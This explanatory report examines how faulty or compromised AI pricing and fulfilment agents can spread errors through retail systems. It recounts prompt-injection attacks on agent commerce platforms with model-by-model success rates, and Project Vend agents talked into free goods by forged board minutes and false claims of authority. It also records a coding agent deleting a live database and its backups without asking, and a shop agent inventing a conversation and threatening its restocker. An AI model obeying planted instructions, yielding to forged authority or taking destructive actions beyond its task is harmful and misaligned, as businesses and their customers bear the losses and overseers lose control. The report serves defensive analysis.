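# How one compromised pricing or fulfilment agent can cause failures across connected business systems

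## What does a pricing or fulfilment agent control, and what is connected to it?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions in other systems as well as producing text. Companies that sell goods have begun to let pricing agents change selling prices or discounts, and to let fulfilment agents order stock, allocate it between warehouses or direct deliveries. A retailer's website, checkout, warehouse and suppliers all act on the numbers these agents write, usually before any person checks them, so one wrong number can lead to mistaken sales, shipments and supplier orders. A downstream system is any system that acts on what an agent writes. The blast radius of a wrong action is the set of systems, products and partners it can affect.

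### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so other software has to turn that text into action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this software the harness. The report describes the model and harness together as a loop in which the model plans a next step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. "Plan" here means output that would look like planning if a person had produced it, and does not imply human-like understanding.

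When a pricing agent sets the price of one product, the harness gives the model yesterday's sales, the stock level, rivals' prices and a standing instruction, perhaps to clear slow stock while keeping a 20% margin. The model might return a structured request to set the price at $57. The harness passes the request to a tool, which is software with permission to change prices, and the tool updates the retailer's records. The model receives a confirmation and moves on to the next product. None of these steps requires a person, although a company can add an approval checkpoint, where the harness holds each request until somebody accepts it.

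Many agents also have a memory, so information from one run affects the next. *Agentic AI* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project), describes this memory and the accounts that agents use. An agent often logs in with a machine account or an access key, which may lack the session-by-session oversight that companies apply to human users.

Sellers automated their prices long before agents existed, using repricers that follow a fixed rule such as "one cent below the cheapest rival, but never below $50". An agent differs from a repricer in its generality, not in having a loop, since Reid and colleagues point out that rule-based automation has one too. A repricer uses the fields its programmer chose and gives the same price for the same inputs, whereas an agent can take in a supplier's email, a page of reviews and a promotional calendar,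 then pick among several tools. The agent is more flexible but less predictable, because language models sometimes fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks or respond differently to a small change of wording. A repricer can be badly wrong as well, but its owner can read the rule and work out why.

### One price change, from catalogue to accounts

The example from here on is an invented online retailer that sells 200 products. It pays $40 for each unit and sells it at $60, and its warehouse holds 300 units of each product. The 60,000 units in stock cost $2.4 million and would bring in $3.6 million at full price.

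Suppose the retailer's pricing agent makes a sensible change, lowering one product from $60 to $57. The table shows how that change moves through the business. The delays and checks are typical of online selling, but they vary considerably with the age of a retailer's software.

| System | What reaches it | Usual delay | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue, the master record of products and prices | The new price | Under a second | Known product, valid number |
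| Retailer's own website | The price, copied from the catalogue | Seconds to minutes | None |
| Marketplaces, other companies' sites where the retailer also sells | The price, in a data feed | Minutes to hours | Some hold back prices outside a range the seller has set |
| Advertising platforms | The price, in a product feed | Minutes to a day | Advertised price matches the web page |
| Checkout | Price, quantity, tax, discounts | Immediate, at each purchase | Valid discount codes |
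| Payment | The total to charge | Seconds | Buyer's card, funds, signs of fraud |
| Order management, which tracks each order | The paid order | Seconds | Stock available, address complete |
| Warehouse | A list of items to pick and pack | Minutes to hours | Right item, right quantity |
| Stock ordering | The number of units sold | The next ordering run, often daily | Approval for large orders |
| Supplier | A purchase order | Minutes, over an electronic link | Stock available, retailer's credit |
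| Accounts | Revenue and cost of each sale | A day to a month | A person reviews margins |

Nearly every link has a check, but hardly any of these checks would catch a wrong price. The advertising platform compares two copies of the price, so an error that appears in both passes. The bank confirms that the buyer can pay $57, but would also approve a mistaken price of $5.70. Warehouse staff don't need to know the price. Comparing the selling price with the cost would expose the error, but this often happens last, in the accounts, after the goods have left. The catalogue already has the data to make this comparison earlier, but the retailer would have to build the check.

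The information also changes form as it moves downstream. Up to checkout it is still a price, and overwriting it corrects it for the next customer. A purchase creates a charge, an order and a parcel, each of which must be reversed separately. Stock-ordering software receives only the number of units sold, so it cannot distinguish a popular product from a mispriced one.

A retailer's ability to stop a connected system depends on who controls that system and what agreements are in place. Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments into three tiers by how much governance the parties share. In the first, one organisation controls everything. In the second, several organisations work under shared rules. The third is an open environment with no central authority. They devised the tiers for dealings between agents, but the division suits ordinary software just as well. The example retailer can switch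 off its own checkout. It has a contract with a marketplace or a supplier, so it can ask them to stop a system they control. It may have no agreement covering a rival's repricer or a shopper's AI agent that reads prices from the public website. Some retailers are trying to set their own rules for this last group. *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reported in October that Walmart had updated its terms for outside shopping agents and added an agent profile feature.

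### One stock order

A stock order moves more slowly and commits more people to physical work. Suppose the fulfilment agent orders 300 units of one product for $12,000. The purchasing system records the order and holds it for a manager if the total exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise, the order goes to the supplier within minutes. The supplier's software checks the retailer's credit and its own stock, then reserves the goods. If the supplier doesn't have enough stock, the software may schedule production and order materials over the following days. A carrier receives a booking, and the retailer's warehouse sets aside space and staff for the delivery.

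When the goods arrive, the accounts department compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice, and pays if they agree. This check, called a three-way match, catches a supplier that ships 250 units and bills for 300. But it doesn't catch an unneeded order for 3,000 units, because all three documents show the same quantity.

A retailer's pricing and fulfilment agents affect each other even if they come from different vendors and no engineer linked them. Reid and colleagues count agents as a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows, and a shared file is enough. In a shop, that file is the sales record. When the pricing agent lowers a price, sales rise, and the fulfilment agent orders stock based on the higher figure. OWASP's draft scoring system for agent risks, AIVSS, describes a hypothetical attack in which criminals send simultaneous purchase requests to an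 online shop, causing its pricing agents to miscalculate discounts and its inventory agents to fail to subtract the units sold.

### Faulty agents, compromised agents and cascades

A faulty agent makes mistakes without outside interference, such as misreading a currency or misplacing a decimal point. A compromised agent is one whose actions an outsider has steered through its inputs, tools or credentials. The catalogue can't distinguish between them, since either can send a well-formed request from an account with permission to make it. The difference matters to the retailer because an attacker can deliberately choose the time and the products, stay just within any limits, and repeat the attack after the retailer has restored the prices.

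In this report, a cascade occurs when one wrong action causes another in a different system. A failure can be large without being a cascade. Suppose a faulty pricing agent raises all 200 prices from $60 to $600 overnight. Customers stop buying, and the retailer loses a day's revenue before an employee restores the prices. If nothing else goes wrong, this is a single failure that ends with the correction. But if the fulfilment agent mistakes that day's lack of sales for a collapse in demand and cancels the week's supplier orders, the failure becomes a cascade. The shelves then run empty even though the prices have been corrected.

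The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 specialists, includes Cascading Failures as item ASI08 (OWASP, 2025). The launch post describes the failure this way: "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact" (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). A release-candidate summary, reproduced in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives a fuller definition: "A single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", and the chain of autonomous actions amplifies the harm. In Sotiropoulos's example, one agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert as authoritative, and together they shut down systems that nobody was attacking.

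The differences between these wordings matter for a shop. The summary covers both accidents and attacks, while the AIVSS description of the matching risk starts with "a security compromise in one AI agent". AIVSS does later list false output that spreads by accident, as well as a case that is neither an attack nor an accident, in which every agent follows a safe and valid instruction but the combination still does damage. The summary also refers to interlinked agents, while the launch post refers to automated pipelines. The launch post's wording is closer to retail, because most of the systems in the table above are ordinary software with no language model in them.

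A price feed will copy a wrong price to every marketplace it serves, even if no agent is involved. A common contrast between agents and traditional software therefore seems overstated. Adversa AI, a security vendor, says that errors in traditional software typically stay local because circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs) and human operators contain them. An agent adds more ways to produce the wrong price, and further decisions follow if other agents act on the consequences.

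Specialists don't agree that cascading failures are among the top risks. When the AIVSS project surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked cascading failures, on average, among the lower of ten risks. Their comments suggest they thought a cascade becomes serious only after an earlier control has failed. That is a fair account of where a cascade starts, but it leaves open how much the spread adds to the total loss.

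### How far such agents are in use

Reid and colleagues described how companies were using agents in mid-2026, after consulting organisations that included mature online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. Companies mainly used agents internally, for work such as coding and research where a person or a test could check the output, or used narrowly limited agents with strict guardrails for outward-facing jobs such as answering customers' queries. Systems of deliberately connected agents were rare, and the researchers had not yet seen an organisation link different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. If that is still true, a cascade in a shop today would most likely run from one agent through ordinary software, perhaps with a second agent reading the same sales record.

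Reports from the autumn point to agents with more authority. *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a shift from recommending products towards managing inventory and completing purchases. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (Gross, 2026) reports that retailers told investors on their second-quarter earnings calls that they were using AI to overhaul their supply chains. "Using AI" could mean anything from forecasting demand for a human buyer to placing the order, which gives an agent much more control. *Supply chains detect fast, act slow* (Daws, 2026) puts the cost of supply-chain disruption at about $184 billion for 2025 and adds that most of this money is still spent on faster detection rather than faster action.

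The large adoption figures are forecasts, such as the projection in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) that 45% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies will have adopted agents to coordinate their supply chains by 2029. The report also describes a hypothetical ship that detects a security risk in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around the Cape of Good Hope, reallocates stock and renegotiates delivery dates with customers within minutes, with no human involved. A lack of technical skill won't hold companies back for long. Reid and colleagues note that firms without their own specialists can already obtain agents through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents.

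Knowing that a company has a pricing agent is therefore less useful than knowing what the agent may do without approval, which retailers seldom publish. A cautious retailer might let its pricing agent cut prices by up to 5% and only recommend larger cuts. Its fulfilment agent might reorder regular products alone, but only recommend a new supplier or an order above $10,000. Even small permitted changes add up if an agent can repeat them. Eight successive cuts of 5% take a $60 product to $39.80, which is below its cost. The example retailer has set no such limits. Its pricing agent can change any of the 200 prices, and its fulfilment agent can send orders straight to suppliers, both without approval.

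## How can one agent come to act wrongly, and has it happened?

The example retailer's agents act without approval, so whether its prices and stock orders are sound depends on what the agents read and who can reach them. An agent can go wrong because a customer talks it into a bad deal, a listing contains hidden instructions, or one of its sources is out of date. Permissions wider than the job requires can turn a small mistake into a large one, and a thief who steals an agent's access key doesn't need to mislead the model. There is public evidence for all five problems, but only the persuasion cases involve agents that set prices and ordered stock for real customers, and those agents ran office snack shops.

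### Customers who talk an agent into a bad price

The fullest record of an AI agent running a shop comes from Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. In spring 2025 they put an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, handled both pricing and fulfilment: it chose what to sell, set the prices, decided when to restock and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the part of the wholesaler.

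The customers were Anthropic employees, who soon began pressing for discounts. The agent gave out many discount codes, let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee had first asked for a cube as a light-hearted request. When more people wanted them, the agent quoted prices without checking their cost. The shop's biggest loss came when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and priced it below cost.

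When one employee questioned the agent's 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For the example retailer, a 25% discount cuts the price of a $60 product to $45, which is $5 above its cost. A second 25% discount cuts the price to $33.75, a loss of $6.25 per unit.

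Customers can influence an agent in this way because a language model receives the owner's instruction to make a profit and the customer's plea for a discount as text in the same input. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but they also train them to help whoever is asking, and Anthropic suspected that this training to be helpful made the agent far too willing to grant requests. The agent did refuse when staff asked for sensitive items or for instructions to make harmful substances, but selling a tungsten cube at a loss is probably nothing like what developers train models to refuse.

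The agent made some errors without any pressure from customers. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The agent was faulty in these cases, whereas staff compromised it when they talked it into discounts, even if they were only having fun.

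Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools. The stock system now always showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and a web browser let it check suppliers' prices and delivery times. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, so a person checked each purchase. The agent's instructions also required it to research cost and delivery before answering a request for a new product, which Anthropic counted among its most effective changes. The agent's prices rose, its delivery estimates got longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

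A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive under the name Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets and told the shopkeeping agent to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep margins at 50% or more. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all of the revenue rather than only part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

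The 80% fall is weak evidence that a supervising agent works, because Anthropic also improved the agents' prompts and its staff were getting tired of haggling. An approval step adds little if the approver tends to make the same mistakes, and the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

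False claims of authority also worked on the shopkeeping agent. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for one option, and the agent accepted this. It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people running the experiment had to restore the original arrangement.

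Anthropic then looked for testers outside the company. The Wall Street Journal agreed in mid-November 2025 to host a machine in its newsroom, and the trial lasted three weeks. The older version of the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the chat, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One journalist convinced it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which went to staff for free. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

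The newsroom then received the newer version, with its chief executive, and for a while the two agents rejected price cuts. That changed when a reporter sent the shopkeeping agent a forged PDF that described the business as a company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's approval powers and halted all for-profit sales. The shopkeeping agent passed this on to the chief executive, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. A human manager would probably have checked with a board member first.

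Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history had filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and that this made it easier for the agent to lose track of its original instructions. If they are right, an attacker can weaken an agent just by keeping the conversation going.

These trials probably overstate how easily a customer could fool a commercial pricing agent today. The journalists had been invited to cause trouble, the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic supplies to its users, and developers have released stronger models since. But the journalists had very little to gain. A criminal who could get the example retailer's 300 units of one product for nothing would gain $18,000 of goods, and would have reason to send far more than 140 messages.

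### Hidden instructions in listings and service descriptions

An outsider can also steer an agent without talking to it. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. A pricing agent that reads rivals' listings and a fulfilment agent that compares suppliers' pages both take in text from people who could profit from misleading them.

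Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, examined software through which AI agents find services, hire one another and make payments. The study, published in July, covers three systems:

- CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and draws on a marketplace of services
- Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit whose agents find one another through a central directory
- AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed permissions called mandates. Louck studied its published sample code.

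Louck counted 33 weaknesses: 11 in CoralOS, eight in uAgents and 14 in AP2. One of the CoralOS weaknesses combines three others, which leaves 32 separate flaws. Louck calls them structural, meaning that an attack on them works whichever model the agent runs. CoralOS, for instance, fetched a payment address from a remote server without checking whose it was. A more capable model wouldn't help, because ordinary software fetches the address and sets up the payment.

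Most of the 13 flaws in the largest group came from systems failing to check what a caller was allowed to do. Another nine involved gaps in timing or stored records, such as a payment check that two simultaneous requests could both pass. In one run, Louck combined a poisoned listing, an access key exposed in a log and an unverified payment address to direct a payment to the wrong account, though the demonstration stopped before any money moved.

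The study's 100% success rate applies to attacks that Louck ran against working systems in their default settings. The evidence for nearly all of the AP2 flaws, and for several others, is an analysis of the code. The double-payment attack depended on timing. With two copies of the program handling requests, it succeeded in 30% to 57% of trials, and in all trials only when Louck synchronised the requests. An attacker would first have to control the CoralOS marketplace's server, or divert the traffic meant for it, to plant a false listing there. Google's bug-reward programme declined the AP2 reports, citing the software's tier.

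CoralOS delivered a poisoned listing to any agent that requested it, but whether the agent followed the planted instruction depended heavily on the model. Louck tested eight models with a service description containing an instruction to pay a different address. He ran three wordings of the instruction at three randomness settings, repeating each combination 20 times, for 180 trials per model and 1,440 in total. An attack counted as successful only if the model selected the attacker's address for payment, so quoting the address while refusing to use it counted as resisting.

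| Model | Developer | Share of trials in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0% |

Louck attributes the differences more to alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, than to size. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, resisted every time, while GPT-4o gave in far more often than the smaller Llama. But eight models are too few to establish the cause, and the study didn't vary training and size separately.

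The result for small models is the most worrying one for retailers. A retailer has reason to choose a cheap model for a pricing agent that reviews 200 products many times a day, and two of the three models in Louck's small, fast class obeyed the planted instruction every time. Attackers can also rehearse cheaply, since all 1,440 trials cost 72 cents in total.

A model that scored zero in 180 trials could still follow planted instructions as much as about 2% of the time. If a model follows one planted instruction in a hundred, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The trials also covered only the choice of a payment address, so they don't show how often a planted instruction would change a selling price, which has no single correct value for a model to keep to.

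### Wrong or outdated information

Agents can also act on information that is wrong by accident. The best-documented retail example is a series of outages at Amazon in March 2026. An AI tool contributed to only some of the problems, and Amazon disputes how much. Neither of the two main incidents involved an agent known to have authority over prices or stock.

On 2 March, Amazon customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, said the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across the company's marketplaces worldwide. It said Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the cause.

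Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage of 5 March, more than 50 times as many as in the previous outage. This time, the reported cause was a change that someone had released to the live systems without following the formal documentation and approval process. Rooprai reported for Reuters that day that the trouble began at around 2 p.m. Eastern time and that Amazon blamed a software deployment. User reports in the United States peaked at about 22,000 on the tracking site Downdetector. Customers could not complete purchases or check product prices, and the outage lasted nearly six hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

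The newspaper had also seen a briefing note for an internal meeting on the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, but did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions.

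In a published correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to user error and said its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. The correction doesn't date the incident. Its description fits the incident on 2 March, for which the reported documents name an AI tool, but Amazon doesn't make that link.

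Both accounts could describe the same events. If an engineer acts on bad advice from an AI tool, one manager might record the tool as a contributing factor and another might record a user error. The Financial Times and Amazon may also disagree less about the new rules than it seems. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary requirement for extra approvals on about 335 critical systems, which would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI to prepare the change. The deleted passage is harder to interpret, because Amazon could have removed it for being wrong or for being embarrassing. The reported cause of the 5 March outage involves no AI tool, so the 6.3 million lost orders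 are not evidence about AI.

In Amazon's case, bad advice from the AI tool got through even though a person stood between the tool and the live system. A fulfilment agent could read a similar page and act on it directly. For example, if an old wiki page gives a supplier's delivery time as 30 days when it is now ten, and a product sells ten units a day, the agent would order 200 more units than it needs, at a cost of $8,000. The same mistake across all 200 products would cost $1.6 million. Misleading market commentary could similarly lead a pricing agent to set the wrong prices. Filters that look for hidden instructions wouldn't help in either case, because the text contains none.

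### Permissions wider than the task

The damage a wrong decision does depends on what the agent has permission to change. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let an AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment". A cost calculator for customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this an extremely limited event that affected a single service in parts of mainland China.

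PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, suffered far more from a similar decision in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, without first asking for help. The volume held the company's live database and its backups, and both were gone within nine seconds.

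The agent could do this because its access token worked well beyond the staging environment. Railway's system then accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the token's permissions and Railway's system more than the model's decision. Crane had an interest in blaming a supplier, but the argument is sound, because the same decision would have destroyed only a test copy if the token had worked only in staging.

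The deletion quickly affected other companies because rental businesses use PocketOS for their core operations, as Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) explains. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, significant data loss and operational chaos for PocketOS and its customers. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand.

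The amount of data permanently lost is less clear. Tom's Hardware (2026), drawing on Crane's public post, reported that months of customer data had gone. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* notes that Railway helped to recover data and improved its safeguards, so the permanent loss was probably smaller than it first appeared. Hackread gives the date as 24 April and Cyber Security News gives it as Friday 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th.

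A shop could make the same mistake with its product catalogue. The example retailer's pricing agent needs to change only the price field. If its access key also lets it delete products, the agent could try to clean up a duplicate entry and remove a product from the website and every marketplace that copies the catalogue. If the key works in both the test and live catalogues, a trial run could change the prices customers pay.

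### Stolen credentials and hijacked tools

An outsider who obtains an agent's credentials can bypass the model. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift belonged to Salesloft, a sales software company, and many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept client records. Each connection relied on a token, a stored key that lets one program log in to another without a password. Attackers stole these tokens and spent about ten days copying data from the connected accounts. Google's threat intelligence team said more than 700 organisations may have been affected, and found that the attackers had searched the copied data for more passwords and keys.

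The attackers' requests carried the tokens of an application that each customer had approved, so they did not need to fool the chat agent. A single theft gave them access to accounts at hundreds of companies, which they used to copy data. If a thief stole similar tokens from the supplier of a pricing agent, and those tokens allowed price changes, the thief could alter the catalogues of many retailers at once.

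An outsider can also gain an agent's permissions by taking over one of its tools. The closest description of such an attack on a purchasing agent is hypothetical. It appears in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output.

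An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools, which nobody had considered a serious risk. Through it, the attacker gains all of the agent's permissions and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The attack takes longer to discover because it is recorded as a trusted agent carrying out permitted actions.

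An attacker working with a dishonest supplier could use the same access to the example retailer's purchasing system to raise a product's contract price from $40 to $44. The order, delivery note and invoice would match, so the accounts department would pay an extra $1,200 on every 300 units.

In a second scenario in the guidance, which is even closer to retail, an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also warn that keys are easier to steal when a company shares them among several agents or never changes them.

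### Is there a recorded cascade across companies?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a hijacked AI pricing or fulfilment agent causing a cascade across companies. Wall Street Journal reporters took control of an agent's prices, but the losses were limited to one vending machine. The PocketOS deletion harmed rental companies, but no outsider had steered the coding agent. As far as the published accounts show, the rental companies' systems lost a service they needed but took no wrong actions of their own. In the Drift breach, the attackers used stolen keys to copy data, and no agent set a price or placed an order for them.

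The lack of a recorded case is only modestly reassuring. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents deliberately, so there have been few opportunities for such a failure. Retailers also have little reason to publicise a pricing loss, and a company might mistake a hijacking for an ordinary error if its logs show only permitted actions from a trusted account. Small cases could therefore have gone unreported, but a large one would be harder to hide because suppliers, marketplaces and customers would each hold part of the evidence.

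## How does one wrong price spread to orders and to competitors?

Repricing software has already put wrong prices on sale at scale, with no AI agent involved. Once a wrong price is live, checkout can accept orders at that price and the warehouse can ship them. The error can also spread to competitors whose software tracks the price and changes their own in response.

### The penny sale of December 2014

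RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, supplied repricing software to independent sellers on Amazon's UK site. At about 7 p.m. on 12 December 2014, the software began sending Amazon wrong prices, some as low as a penny. The video games retailer Go2Games said it had shipped £10,990.78 of goods for which customers had paid £146.59 (Channel 4 News, *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Another seller complained of losing $15,000 of stock within 40 minutes (Fortune, *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, 2014). These are the sellers' own figures, and some may value the goods at their normal selling price rather than at cost.

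The error spread widely because so many sellers relied on one supplier, RepricerExpress. Business Insider India's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reports estimates that about 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items were affected. Both estimates came from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. The item estimate presumably counts items on sale at a wrong price, which would be far more than customers bought.

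RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices by about 8 p.m., but this did not correct the prices already on Amazon. Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* that restoring those took a few more hours. At 11.08 p.m. the company told clients it was still restoring the original prices, and it had largely finished by early Saturday morning. The software was therefore faulty for about an hour, but some wrong prices probably stayed on sale for at least four.

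### Why the warehouse shipped penny orders

Many of the sellers used Fulfilment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores a seller's stock and packs and posts each order without checking the price. Amazon's warehouses posted the penny orders overnight, before some sellers knew anything was wrong. One seller wrote on ChannelX that his own packing team checked the price of every order and would have held the penny orders back.

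Amazon said that it had immediately cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, at no cost to the sellers. City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p* reported that Amazon would not cancel or reimburse orders that it had already shipped or charged to the customer. Amazon usually charged customers when it shipped their orders, so whether an order was cancelled depended largely on how soon it shipped. Practical Ecommerce carried reports that priority and two-day orders had shipped while many slower ones had not.

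Some sellers thought Amazon could have stopped more orders. Lora Von Bury, quoted by Business Insider India, called Amazon within an hour and was assured that the orders would stop. Fifty hours later, an Amazon employee managed to stop only two of the remaining 30. Sellers told City A.M. that hundreds of orders were still going out, whereas Amazon spoke of a small number. Both accounts could be true, because neither company published the total.

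Sellers lost money on fees as well as goods. Mehboob Rasool, who sold furniture and electrical products, told City A.M. that Amazon had charged him about £4,800 in fees after customers bought 12,000 products at a fraction of their price. That is around 40p a product, or about 40 times what a customer paid for any item priced at a penny.

Sellers who cancelled wrongly priced orders to contain the error could damage their ratings. Amazon scored sellers partly on cancellations and customer feedback, so its software counted these cancellations as bad service. Stuart Cameron of the online retailer Face & Co said his account had gone from excellent to poor within hours, and he expected to lose orders for months. Amazon had promised not to penalise sellers, but customers had already begun leaving one-star reviews. Another seller said that because of bad feedback, some shops had lost the Buy Box,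 the prominent position that gets most of a product's sales.

A much shorter mistake can also be expensive. In *URGENT*, a post on Amazon's forum, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C described listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to see how the fees would change. Customers, or more likely bots, bought 30 units, and 18 of them shipped even though an account manager had promised to cancel the orders. The post is undated and unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the seller gave up about £10,600 on the 18 units.

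A recent failure at the Texas supermarket chain H-E-B looks similar, but its cause is unknown. IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos After Shoppers Cash In* (2026) describes customers who claimed to have received online orders without paying, and employees who returned cancelled groceries to the shelves. The company suspended online ordering across the state and resumed it on 2 July. Rocha and Ibarra's *H-E-B resumes curbside, home delivery orders after self-imposed pause, spokesperson says* (2026) reports that the company ruled out a software crash and a security breach but gave no other explanation. The case is therefore not evidence about pricing software or AI agents. It does show that packing orders in your own shops has an advantage, because staff can put back whatever customers haven't yet collected.

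### What the same error would cost the example retailer

Suppose that the example retailer's pricing agent misplaces a decimal point and cuts all 200 products from $60 to $6. Each unit costs the retailer $40, and posting it costs another $5, so every order that ships loses $39. The total depends on four numbers:

Loss = products × orders per hour for each product × loss per order × hours to stop

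If each product attracts 600 one-unit orders an hour, the retailer loses 200 × 600 × $39, or $4.68 million an hour ($78,000 a minute). The warehouse holds only 300 units of each product, so they sell out in half an hour. By then the retailer has lost $39 on each of 60,000 units, or $2.34 million.

Stock limits the loss only if the shop stops selling when it runs out. The fulfilment agent detects that 200 products are selling faster than ever and orders more of each. Many shops keep taking orders once new stock is on the way, and some have suppliers send goods directly to customers. In either case, the checkout can keep selling at $6 after the shelves are empty, so the fulfilment agent has removed the limit on the loss.

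| Time to stop | Loss if sales end when stock runs out | Loss if restocking keeps every product on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| 10 minutes | $780,000 | $780,000 |
| 30 minutes | $2.34 million | $2.34 million |
| 1 hour | $2.34 million | $4.68 million |
| 8 hours | $2.34 million | $37.44 million |

The last figure would require 960,000 orders, and the orders would surely stop before then. The suppliers might run out of goods or refuse further credit, or there might not be enough bargain hunters. Those limits depend on other people, whereas the retailer knows how much stock it holds. The false demand also reaches the suppliers, who may expand production to meet it.

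The weakest assumption is the 600 orders an hour. The forum seller sold 30 units in a minute, equivalent to 1,800 an hour, so 600 is possible for one attractive product that bots have found. It is less likely for 200 products at once. With a tenth as many orders, the retailer would lose $7,800 a minute and the stock would last five hours. An employee who noticed after an hour would then prevent four-fifths of the damage, whereas at the original rate the stock would have run out half an hour earlier.

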